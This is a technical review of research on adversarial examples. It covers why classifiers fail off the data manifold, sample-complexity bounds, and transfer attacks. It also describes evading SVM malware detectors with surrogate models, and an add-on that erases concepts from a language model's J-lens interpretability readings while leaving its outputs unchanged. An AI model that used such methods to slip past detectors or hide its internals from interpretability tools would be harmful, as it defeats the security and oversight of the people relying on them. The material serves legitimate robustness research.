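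Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of the same overfitting. Tilting is a plausible explanation, but overfitting is a less convincing cause of the tilt. The network that Prach and Lampert trained on that thinnest third alone did far better than guessing on unseen test images. Thin directions therefore contain information about the class, and using them can improve a network's accuracy on new data as well as on its training set. *Adversarial training*, which trains a network on attacked inputs, may reduce the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures this to explain why adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lay closer to the image manifold.

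### Very far from the data

Empty and thin directions explain why a short step off the data can change a label. Far from the data, the behaviour of a large family of networks follows from their architecture alone. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in 2015 that networks can label "fooling images", which people cannot recognise, with high confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such confidence is almost unavoidable for ReLU networks if inputs can be arbitrarily large.

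They proved that for almost every input x, the network's confidence in one of its classes approaches 100% as x is multiplied by a growing number t. The proof has four steps.

1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as the pattern of active neurons stays the same, the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and each region is convex.
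2. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good.
3. In that last region, the score of class k is t(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. Unless there is a tie, one class has the largest slope vₖ·x, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to t.
4. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the leading class a probability of 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes. As the leads grow, this approaches 1.

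With two classes and a lead of 0.5t, for example, the confidence is 62% at t = 1, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes vₖ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. It covers convolutional and residual networks with ReLUs, but not every modern architecture. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network and so keeps the final scores bounded (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*).

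The theorem also does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, and every ray soon leaves it. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how far a ray has to go by multiplying images of random static by increasing factors until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, so most of the scaled images were no longer valid. When they clipped the values back to between 0 and 1, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the images are nearly white with scattered darker specks. They are valid inputs, but much further from any photograph than an attack limited to 8/255 could move one.

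Classifiers built from RBFs behave in the opposite way. Suppose the score of each class k is a sum of bumps on the training points,

fₖ(x) = Σⱼ αₖⱼ exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²).

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let K be the number of classes. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights αₖⱼ, and call the largest of these sums A. Hein and colleagues prove that if

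r² ≥ (1/γ) log( A / log(1 + Kδ) ),

then every class has a probability within δ of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and δ = 0.01, the distance needed is about 2.64. Any input further than that from all the training points gets a probability between 9% and 11% for every class.

An RBF classifier has low confidence far from the training data, as one would want on inputs unlike anything it has seen. But its score also becomes flat there, for the same reason, and this flatness caused the gradient attacks on RBF SVMs to get stuck. An RBF classifier can therefore be appropriately uncertain far from the data and still have adversarial examples that a simple attack fails to find.

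### Ordinary shifts and optimised inputs

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that on many realistic inputs, networks' predictions drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best answer a model could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data, or 10% for each class in CIFAR-10. From the theorem on ReLU networks, one might instead expect a network to become more confident as its inputs become stranger.

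Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with image and text models. The shifted inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of familiar objects, and product reviews by different users. They trained a simple classifier to tell each test set from the training data, which measured how far the test set had shifted. They then compared the network's predicted probabilities with the constant answer to measure the drift. The more easily the simple classifier could separate the two sets, the closer the predictions were to the constant.

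In Kang and colleagues' explanation, the weight matrices of a trained network act strongly on only a few directions, and the internal representations of training inputs line up with those directions. Representations of unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so they shrink as they pass through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the representation at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output closely matched the constant answer.

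This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because the two results concern different inputs. A sketch or a noisy photograph has pixel values of ordinary size, and a network that passes on little of its signal produces small scores. Along a ray, the input grows without limit while the biases stay fixed, so even a weak response to the input eventually dominates them.

Adversarial examples were an exception to the drift toward the constant answer. Kang and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient. The simple classifier could distinguish the attacked digits from the training data more easily than it could ordinary test digits. Yet the MNIST classifier's predictions on the attacked digits were further from the constant answer, and their internal representations were larger than those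 of the originals at every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the input with the network's weights, an alignment that ordinary unfamiliar inputs lack.

They found another exception that involved no attack. A network trained to estimate age from photographs made predictions closer to the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but further from it when they added speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can produce a strong response by accident if it contains a feature the network has learned to use.

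Hein and colleagues compared networks' confidence on unoptimised and optimised inputs. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixel values at random, then blurred them and restored the contrast. They then ran an attack that could change each value by up to 0.3 to raise the network's confidence in any class. The table gives the average confidence in the most likely class for ordinarily trained networks.

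| Training data | Test images | Noise | Noise after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

All four networks were less confident on noise than on test images, consistent with the drift that Kang and colleagues describe. But their confidence stayed far above that of a fully cautious answer, which would be 10% for the first three networks and 1% for the last. The attack eliminated this drift. The typical output in a region without training data is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can find there. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise, which helped against this attack.

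### How much of the input space a class covers

If an attack can start from noise and reach full confidence, the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class must extend far beyond the photographs of that class. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how far. For a class c, they consider every image x that the network assigns to c with a probability above 90%:

{ x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

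They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072.

No one can list such a set, so they sampled it with a search much like an adversarial attack. Each sample starts as an image of uniform random static. The search follows the gradient of log p(c | x) upwards, clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after each step, and stops once p(c | x) exceeds 90%. It can move any distance from the starting point. They collected up to a million samples and estimated the set's dimension in two ways.

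The first measure is the participation ratio. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal component, the ratio is

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ².

If there are ten components and all have equal variance, the ratio is 10. If one has variance 1 and the other nine have variance 0.01, the ratio is about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

The second measure, which can handle curved surfaces, uses each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. On a surface of dimension d, a fraction 2^(−d) of the samples have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first. That is half the samples in one dimension and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Estimating a high dimension requires an enormous number of samples, so the estimates for the networks are lower bounds.

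For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, with a confidence threshold of 80%, the participation ratio was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for natural images. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people would. They propose this as the origin of adversarial examples, because if the set of images a network confidently labels "cat" fills almost the whole space, every picture of a dog is close to it.

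Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, because a network trained on ten fixed labels might be a special case. CLIP gives each image and each text a vector and compares the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. The researchers collected images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom". This threshold is strict, since real photographs reach only about 0.3 with such simple prompts, and white noise about 0.25. At full resolution, the participation ratio was above 135,000, and the collected images looked like noise.

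A prompt of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", produced a set whose dimension was statistically indistinguishable from that of the meaningful prompts. So a large set isn't evidence that the model has learned a broad concept of a bedroom. The search can reach almost any target vector from almost any starting image, whether or not the text means anything.

### Does the size of these sets explain adversarial examples?

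Salvatore and colleagues tested their explanation on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, although they had not been trained to. The most robust still had a participation ratio of about 250, well above the 10 of natural images. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged across classes from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the samples shown was recognisable. In one with 71.07%, it was 80 for deer and 133 for dogs, and some samples looked like the animals. The correlation between dimension and robustness also held on ImageNet.

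A simple model shows how dimension could affect distance. Replace the network's set by a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre, and ask how far it is from a random image. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The full formula is

E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

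where R is an average radius of the ellipsoid. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own dimensions if the image lies beyond its surface. For CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

The model predicts the right direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, while an attack limited to 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74, so the attack could not reach even an ellipsoid that filled every dimension. In real networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance their search moved each image fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets towards zero for the highest. Searches that started from natural images gave slightly shorter distances.

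The dimension estimate is hard to interpret because the samples start as static. A million images of pure static, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If the search has to move each image only slightly before the network is confident, the samples will still be almost pure static, and the ratio will be close to 3,060 whatever the shape of the set. The figure for the standard network therefore mainly shows that almost any static image is close to one that the network confidently labels "cat", which concerns distance more than dimension. For robust networks, the search has to move the images much further, which gives the samples more structure in common and lowers the ratio. So the correlation between robustness and dimension is partly the same finding as the correlation between robustness and distance.

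In the strict mathematical sense, the set of high-confidence images has full dimension for every network whose output varies continuously. If the confidence is above 90% at some image, it stays above 90% in a small ball around that image, and a ball has all 3,072 dimensions. Networks differ in how widely the samples found by the search spread in each direction. The comparison with people is also uneven, because a collection of photographs is only a small part of what people would recognise. They would also confidently label a cartoon dog or a photograph with faint noise added.

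The evidence is also correlational. Most robust networks owe their robustness to adversarial training, which may lower the measured dimension as a side effect rather than improve robustness by lowering it. Testing this would require lowering the dimension by other means and checking whether robustness improves. Salvatore and colleagues propose lowering it as a goal but have not trained a network that way.

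### Can the output off the data still be informative?

These results leave open whether a network's behaviour away from the data is arbitrary or still reflects something it has learned. In the linear example it is arbitrary, because the weights on the empty coordinates are random. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) examined the same question in language models, with mixed results.

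Hidden states are the vectors that a language model computes between its layers. Like natural images, they occupy only a small part of the space available to them. A recent tool called the J-lens reads a hidden state by estimating how small changes to it would affect the model's final layer, then converting the result into word probabilities. The estimate is an average of derivatives, each of which has one part along the surface where hidden states occur and another that points off it.

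Mackey and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, the off-manifold part can be almost anything. One can change the model so that the J-lens reading changes while the model's outputs on actual data stay the same. They also did this in practice, training a small add-on that erased chosen concepts from the reading without changing the outputs. They cite Anders and colleagues, who in 2020 used a similar argument to manipulate gradient-based explanations of classifiers.

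In unmodified models, however, the readings became substantially worse when Mackey and colleagues removed the off-manifold part and kept only the part along the surface. They point out that regularisation and the network's limited capacity both shape the model's behaviour off the surface, so it is not arbitrary in practice. The data alone permit many continuations, but training tends to select some over others.

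The experiment was on hidden states rather than the pixels that an image attack changes, so it does not show that an image classifier's off-manifold gradient is also informative. It is still evidence against treating every off-manifold gradient as leftover noise.

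## Why do finite samples say so little about these regions?

A classifier's output away from the training data may reflect something it has learned, but the training examples provide little evidence to confirm or correct it. The fewer examples there are nearby, the less evidence they provide. An attacker who trains a copy of the classifier also has few examples in these regions.

### The target's error and the surrogate's error

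The target's score g estimates the truth from the defender's data, and the surrogate's score ĝ estimates g from the attacker's data. Both estimates are poor where data are scarce, but the consequences differ.

An attack may move a malicious file to a point x where p(x) is close to zero. If g(x) = −0.3, the target mislabels the file as legitimate and the attack succeeds, however improbable the file is. If instead ĝ(x) = −0.3 but g(x) = 0.2, the surrogate incorrectly predicts that the file will evade the target, and the target detects it. Such an x is called a false evasion point. The target's correct label may be luck, since no data near x supported its value of 0.2 either.

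An attacker with perfect knowledge cannot end at a false evasion point, because the score they lower is the one that decides the label. Biggio and colleagues added a density term to their attack because flat regions of the score can trap any attacker, and because an attacker who works with a surrogate can end at a false evasion point.

An attacker who can query the target can also reduce the surrogate's error directly, by getting the target's labels at points along the attack's path and retraining ĝ on them. The defender has no comparable source of true labels, because someone would have to judge inputs that hardly ever occur.

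### Counting the samples near a point

The simplest way to estimate a function at x is to average the values observed in a small window around x. Let the window have width h in each of d dimensions, and let each observed value have noise with variance σ².

1. The window has volume h^d, so a sample falls into it with probability of about h^d·p(x).
2. Out of n samples, it contains about N = n·h^d·p(x).
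3. The average of N independent values has variance σ²/N.

The variance of the estimate is therefore about

σ² / ( n · h^d · p(x) ),

which grows without limit as p(x) approaches zero.

Textbook variance bounds often leave out the density p(x). Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give σ²/(nh) in one dimension and about 1/(nh^d) in d dimensions. The University of Washington's *Lecture 7* states the assumption that permits this omission, that p(x) stays above some positive constant everywhere, but the assumption fails in an unsupported region.

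The table is for 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution and a window that extends 0.1 to either side of its centre.

| Centre of the window | Samples expected in it | Chance that it is empty | Draws needed to expect 797 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 797 | Practically zero | 10,000 |
| 2 | 109 | Practically zero | 73,000 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 76% | 29 million |
| 6 | 0.00001 | Over 99.99% | 620 billion |

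If σ is 1, the estimate at 0 has a standard error of about 0.035. At 4, there is usually nothing to average.

A wider window would catch more samples, but it would also average over places where the true function has a different value. If the function changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a window of width h can add an error of about h. In one dimension, the best compromise makes this error about as large as the standard error, which gives a width, and an error, proportional to (1/(n·p(x)))^(1/3). Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, prove that least squares over such functions achieves

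( log n / (n·p(x)) )^(1/3)

up to a constant, and that no other estimator can improve on this rate. They describe n·p(x) as the local effective sample size. Where the density is 1,000 times lower, the error is ten times larger.

Their result covers regions where data is sparse, but it excludes empty regions because it requires the density to stay above a floor that depends on n. Even for the smoothest densities they consider, that floor is n^(−2/5)·log n, or 0.23 for 10,000 samples. Data spread evenly over the input range, 0 to 1, would have a density of 1. If the distribution never produces data in some interval, collecting more samples from it does not help. At a distance D from the nearest possible data point, a function with slope at most 1 can differ from its value at that point by up to D, however large n is.

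Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov had ordinary changes of population in mind, such as using a model fitted to one hospital's patients at another hospital with a different age distribution. The prediction error is largest when the new patients are concentrated where the old data were sparse, and an attacker can deliberately choose inputs from such regions.

### What dimension adds

The factor h^d also reduces the number of samples in a window, even where the density is highest. At the peak of a standard normal distribution, a window of ±0.1 along each axis contains on average about 797 of 10,000 samples in one dimension, 63 in two, 5 in three and 0.4 in four. To contain 797 samples in ten dimensions, the window would have to extend 1.22 standard deviations either way along every axis. The estimate would no longer be local, because the window would span the middle 78% of the data on each axis.

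According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, the squared error in estimating a function with bounded slope from n samples in d dimensions shrinks at the rate n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving that error takes 2.8 times as much data in one dimension and 2,048 times as much in 20 dimensions. Pope and colleagues estimated a range for the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 that includes 20.

Linear regression avoids this because its squared error is about d/n, so doubling the data halves the error in any dimension. It assumes that the slopes are the same everywhere, which lets data in one place determine the value in another. A neural network also relies on assumptions, which come from its architecture and training. The variance formula measures only how well nearby data determine the answer, so it doesn't predict a network's error in an empty region, where the answer depends on these assumptions.

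The density term in Biggio and colleagues' attack has the same weakness, since a kernel density estimate is essentially a count of neighbours. A count of N has a relative error of about 1/√N, or 3.5% at the centre of the one-dimensional example. At 4, a count in the ±0.1 window gives a density of zero about three times in four, and a single sample in the window makes the estimate 3.6 times too high. Biggio and colleagues' kernel has long tails, so their estimate never falls to zero. But they computed it from at most the 50 nearest legitimate files, in a space of about 100 features. Far from the data, such an estimate mainly reflects the distance to the nearest files. That is enough to pull an attack back towards those files, but not to tell which of two remote points is more likely to occur.

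### Why robustness can take more examples

A classifier can be trained on enough examples to be almost perfectly accurate but too few to be robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes normally distributed around opposite points, θ and −θ, with the same variance in every coordinate.

For example, suppose each input has 3,072 coordinates, as in a CIFAR-10 image, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. A linear classifier can use one training example, multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), as its weight vector w. Each weight is then a signal of size 1 plus noise of typical size 4.

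On new inputs of the positive class, the score w·x averages about 3,070 with a standard deviation of about 900, so the error rate is well under 1%. The noise in the weights mostly cancels in the sum over coordinates. An attacker who knows w can prevent this cancellation by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is about 10,100, and most of it comes from noise. With ε = 0.3, the score falls by about 3,030, and the classifier mislabels about half of the inputs.

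A robust classifier exists for this task. If the weights were exactly θ, the same attack would lower the score by only 920 out of 3,072, and the classifier would almost never be wrong. Averaging just four training examples halves the noise in the weights and brings the error under attack below 1%.

More generally, Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so that one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. They show that averaging a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for robustness. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm does appreciably better than chance under attack. For fixed ε, the extra data needed for robustness therefore grow roughly as √d.

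The gap between the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy and for robustness depends on the distribution. In the second model, every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1 and matches the value typical of its class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. It is also enough for robustness, because rounding each coordinate of an attacked input to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1. Attacked inputs in this model always lie outside the data distribution, since values such as 0.7 never occur in the data. But the classifier needs no examples there, because its designer already knows which values are possible. Adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

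Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on attacked images. Their CIFAR-10 network fitted its training set fully even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images, against about 87% ordinary accuracy. On SVHN's house-number images, with over 600,000 training examples, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. A shortage of data would produce both results, but real images are not normally distributed, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

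*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a review of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, lists generated data among the ways to enlarge a training set. In the model with normally distributed classes, generating data cannot remove the limit, because the lower bound covers every algorithm that starts from n examples, including one that fits a generative model to them and trains on a million images drawn from it. Generated data can help if the generator has learned from other data, or if its design contains correct assumptions that the classifier lacks. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47% in 2018 to more than 70% at the top of RobustBench, but network size, training methods and the use of generated images all changed in those years, so the rise does not show how much the generated images contributed.

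### How much of the neighbourhood the training points cover

A classifier that is robust at every natural input must correctly classify all points within ε of the data manifold. Adversarial training works with balls of radius ε around the training examples. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) examine what share of the manifold's ε-neighbourhood those balls fill. This share depends on the codimension, which is the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the manifold.

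For a k-dimensional manifold M in d dimensions and n training points, they prove that the share is at most

π^(k/2) · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · n·ε^k / vol(M),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions and vol(M) is the manifold's k-dimensional volume. The proof assumes that vol(M) is finite and that ε is small enough for the neighbourhood not to run into itself where the manifold bends. For a surface (k = 2), the bound simplifies to 2π·n·ε² / (d × area).

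Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built a test set from two parallel squares, one per class, each 20 units wide and set 2 units apart. With 450 training points on a regular grid, balls of radius 1 cover both squares completely. The squares' total area is 800, so with ε = 1 the bound is about 3.5/d. The balls fill at most 3.5% of the neighbourhood in 102 dimensions and at most 0.7% in 502 dimensions. Filling all of it in 502 dimensions would take at least 64,000 points.

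Balls of radius ε around a finite set of training points cover little of the neighbourhood because each ball narrows with height above the surface, reaching only √(ε² − t²) sideways at height t. In high codimension, nearly all of the neighbourhood's volume lies close to the maximum height, ε. With 500 dimensions off the surface and ε = 1, half of the volume is above t = 0.9986. A ball reaches only about 0.05 sideways there, while neighbouring training points are 1.4 apart.

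Low coverage does not by itself produce adversarial examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, is right far outside the balls around the training points, because moving straight off a surface hardly changes which training point is closest. On flat manifolds like the squares, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a method which guarantees correct labels only inside the balls can need at least 2^(k/2) times as many points as nearest neighbour, a factor of 1,024 for k = 20. The relevance of the covering bound therefore depends on how a method behaves outside the balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state that adversarial examples will remain "if the method behaves arbitrarily outside" them, and *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) repeats this condition.

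Real networks did worse than nearest neighbour in the experiments, though their behaviour in these regions is not entirely arbitrary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks adversarially on the two squares, and attacks still found adversarial examples at distances below 1, more easily as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 1,682 and then 6,498 helped, but the networks remained less robust than nearest neighbour trained on only 450 points.

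Nearest neighbour's advantage is less clear on real images. On MNIST, it kept 78% accuracy on images that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%, but the attack had optimised those images against the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbour fooled it with images that began to look like the target digit.

### When more data are enough

In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) ask which methods become robust as the training set grows without limit. They assume that inputs of different classes are more than 2r apart, so some classifier is both accurate and robust to changes of size r.

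Nearest neighbour then becomes robust at any radius below r. Kernel classifiers, which take a vote weighted by distance, also do if the weights fall off fast enough and the bandwidth shrinks as data accumulate. The training points near an input then eventually outweigh all the distant ones, even when an attacker has moved the input off the data.

Histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and take a majority vote in each, do not become robust as the training set grows. Suppose two equally common classes are spread evenly, one between 0 and 0.25 and the other between 0.5 and 1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never receives a training point, so the classifier gives it a default label, here the second class. An attacker who can move inputs by up to r = 0.1 can push any input between 0.15 and 0.25 into that cell, so 20% of all inputs remain vulnerable even as ordinary accuracy approaches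 100%.

More data can even make a histogram less robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested nearest neighbour and histogram classifiers on two interlocking half-moons in the plane. As the training set grew, nearest neighbour's robust accuracy approached 100%, while the histogram's settled at about 50%. The histogram's cells probably shrank as data accumulated, which left empty cells with the default label close to inputs of the other class.

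These guarantees hold only in the limit, so we can't use them to work out how many examples are enough. In high dimensions the number could be enormous. But the histogram fails because of its rule for empty cells, not because of sampling noise, and no amount of data from the same distribution can correct that rule.

### Attacks made on a copy

An attack transfers if an input optimised against the surrogate also fools the target. Two local estimates made from independent samples disagree most where both have few neighbours, because the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. In the normally distributed example, an attacker who doesn't know the target's weights might train a surrogate on one fresh example. The surrogate's weights then share the target's signal but not its noise. A change computed from the target's own weights would lower the target's score by 3,030, but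 one computed from the surrogate's weights lowers it by only about 180. Nearly all the attacked inputs that fool the surrogate are false evasion points.

In their proof, however, Schmidt and colleagues take any given training set and construct one perturbation per class that defeats every learning algorithm trained on it. The perturbations shift the inputs so that the two classes can't be told apart from the training examples alone. Errors caused by a finite sample can therefore transfer perfectly between models trained on that sample.

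Attacks can transfer between models trained on different samples. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogate malware detectors on none of the files used to train their targets, and attacks crafted on the surrogates worked almost as well as attacks crafted on the targets themselves. This is probably because each surrogate was an SVM of the same type as its target. Two linear classifiers that agree on which keywords suggest a harmless file will also agree far from the data, because each applies the same weights everywhere.

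Image classifiers of different designs have less in common. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, attribute failed transfer between networks to attacks that drift off the data manifold, where the networks' boundaries diverge. They computed attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on 12 other networks with 5,000 ImageNet images. Their method processes the attacked image before it enters ResNet-50, to remove changes that point off the manifold. It also learns a better starting point for the attack by using three slightly altered copies of ResNet-50.

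The method raised the average success rate from 22.52% to 39.28% across 16 combinations of existing attacks. The gain varied widely between targets. With plain projected gradient descent as the base attack, success rose from 37.52% to 70.00% on DenseNet, another convolutional network, but only from 5.56% to 7.62% on ConViT-B, a transformer. Liu and colleagues also tested the method's two parts separately with this base attack.

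| Attack | Average success over 12 targets |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 15.24% |
| With the anchoring step only | 20.21% |
| With the learned starting point only | 20.04% |
| With both | 28.59% |

Transfer clearly improved, but there is only weak evidence that staying near the manifold caused the improvement. The learned starting point involves no manifold and helped almost as much as anchoring. The default anchoring step shrinks the image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again. This removes fine detail and may remove some off-manifold changes, but a blurred adversarial image is not necessarily close to any natural one. An older attack based on random resizing reached 31.71% on the same targets without either part of the new method.

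Liu and colleagues' comparison of anchoring steps only partly supports the manifold explanation. Passing the image through a large diffusion model, which should bring it closer to natural images than resizing does, raised the full method's success rate to 32.74%. But a compact diffusion model gave 25.40%, less than resizing. A network trained to remove noise gave 21.28%, while simply reducing the number of brightness levels gave 28.56%. If closeness to natural images were the main cause, the denoising network should not have had the lowest success rate.

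A more direct test would measure how far each attacked image lies from natural ones and compare transfer between images that fool the surrogate equally well but differ in that distance. It would also have to separate the effect of architecture from that of sampling. Networks trained on the same images can still make different predictions far from the data because their architectures extrapolate differently.

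## Are the adversarial examples that attacks find really off the data?

Adversarial images lie off the data by most measures researchers have tried. But so do images with random noise added, and classifiers usually label those correctly, so lying off the data doesn't by itself explain why a classifier gets an adversarial image wrong. Researchers have a fairly clear answer about where adversarial images lie, but not about what causes the errors.

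### Distance to a known surface

Nobody can write down the surface on which photographs lie. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, got around this by building a dataset, FONTS, from a program that draws every image. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, at 28 × 28 pixels, and six numbers set each letter's position, shear, size and rotation. For an attacked image x̃, they searched for the closest image that the program could draw with the same letter and typeface:

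π(x̃) = dec(z̃), where z̃ minimises ‖dec(z) − x̃‖.

Here dec is the program and z holds the six numbers. The distance from x̃ to π(x̃) is then the distance to the surface.

Stutz and colleagues attacked ordinary networks with projected gradient descent, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and stopped as soon as the label changed. The valid letter closest to the adversarial example was almost always the original test image, so the example's distance from the surface was about equal to the size of the perturbation. This means the attack had left the surface at nearly a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the surface near each image by the flat space that 50 neighbouring images span.

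A right angle to the manifold doesn't distinguish an attack from noise, because a random change would also be nearly perpendicular to it. In an image of 784 pixels, a random change has on average only 6/784 of its squared length along any six given directions, so its distance from a six-dimensional manifold would be 99.6% of its length. With 50 dimensions the figure is 97%. The distance itself is informative, since adversarial examples that Stutz and colleagues built to stay on the manifold measured closer to it than ordinary adversarial examples.

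They also give a reason why gradients in particular should point off the surface. After successful training, the loss L is close to zero at all natural inputs near x. If it is constant there, a short move along the surface in any direction t leaves it unchanged, so

∇L(x) · t = 0

for every such t, and the gradient has no component along the surface. The argument assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes on natural inputs near x.

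### What a generative model can tell

*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) estimates the density of attacked images directly. It uses PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the values before it, trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of a whole image. Researchers usually report this in bits per value, which is −log₂(likelihood) divided by the 3,072 values in an image, so a higher figure means a less likely image. CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0 bits per value.

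To test whether an image came from the training distribution, Song and colleagues used PixelCNN to compare its likelihood with those of the N training images. If T training images are no more likely than the new image, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). Ordinary test images had p-values spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, as expected. Images attacked at 8/255 had much lower p-values, especially when the attack made larger changes, even though PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier. In their review, Xiong and colleagues report that adversarial examples are common in low-density regions, which they consider intuitive because such regions contain too few samples.

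Random noise complicates this explanation. Song and colleagues shifted each pixel value by a random whole number between −8 and 8. Of 10,000 noisy images, 9,874 exceeded 4.5 bits per value, compared with 175 of the original images. An increase was expected, because even a perfect model needs about 4.1 bits per value to describe noise with 17 equally likely levels. By the 4.5-bit measure, nearly all the noisy images lay outside the training distribution, yet the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%.

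Song and colleagues then constructed a second classifier that copies the first below 4.5 bits per value and guesses at random above that threshold. They calculated that it would score about 90.6% on clean test images but only 11.0% on noisy ones. The two classifiers have nearly the same accuracy on clean test images, so the clean data do not determine how a classifier behaves on noisy images. The first classifier's tolerance of noise must come from its architecture and training.

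The PixelDefend defence is closer to an experiment. It changes each pixel value by up to 16 levels, towards values that PixelCNN assigns a higher probability, then passes the image to the unchanged classifier. On images attacked at 8/255 with a method by Carlini and Wagner, accuracy rose from 0% to 78%. With an iterative gradient attack, it rose from 0% to 46%. Moving the images back towards the data corrected many of the classifier's mistakes.

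However, those attacks had targeted only the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the defence and the classifier together and reduced accuracy to 9% at about the same ε. So most test images have a nearby input that the classifier still mislabels after the defence uses PixelCNN to make that input more likely.

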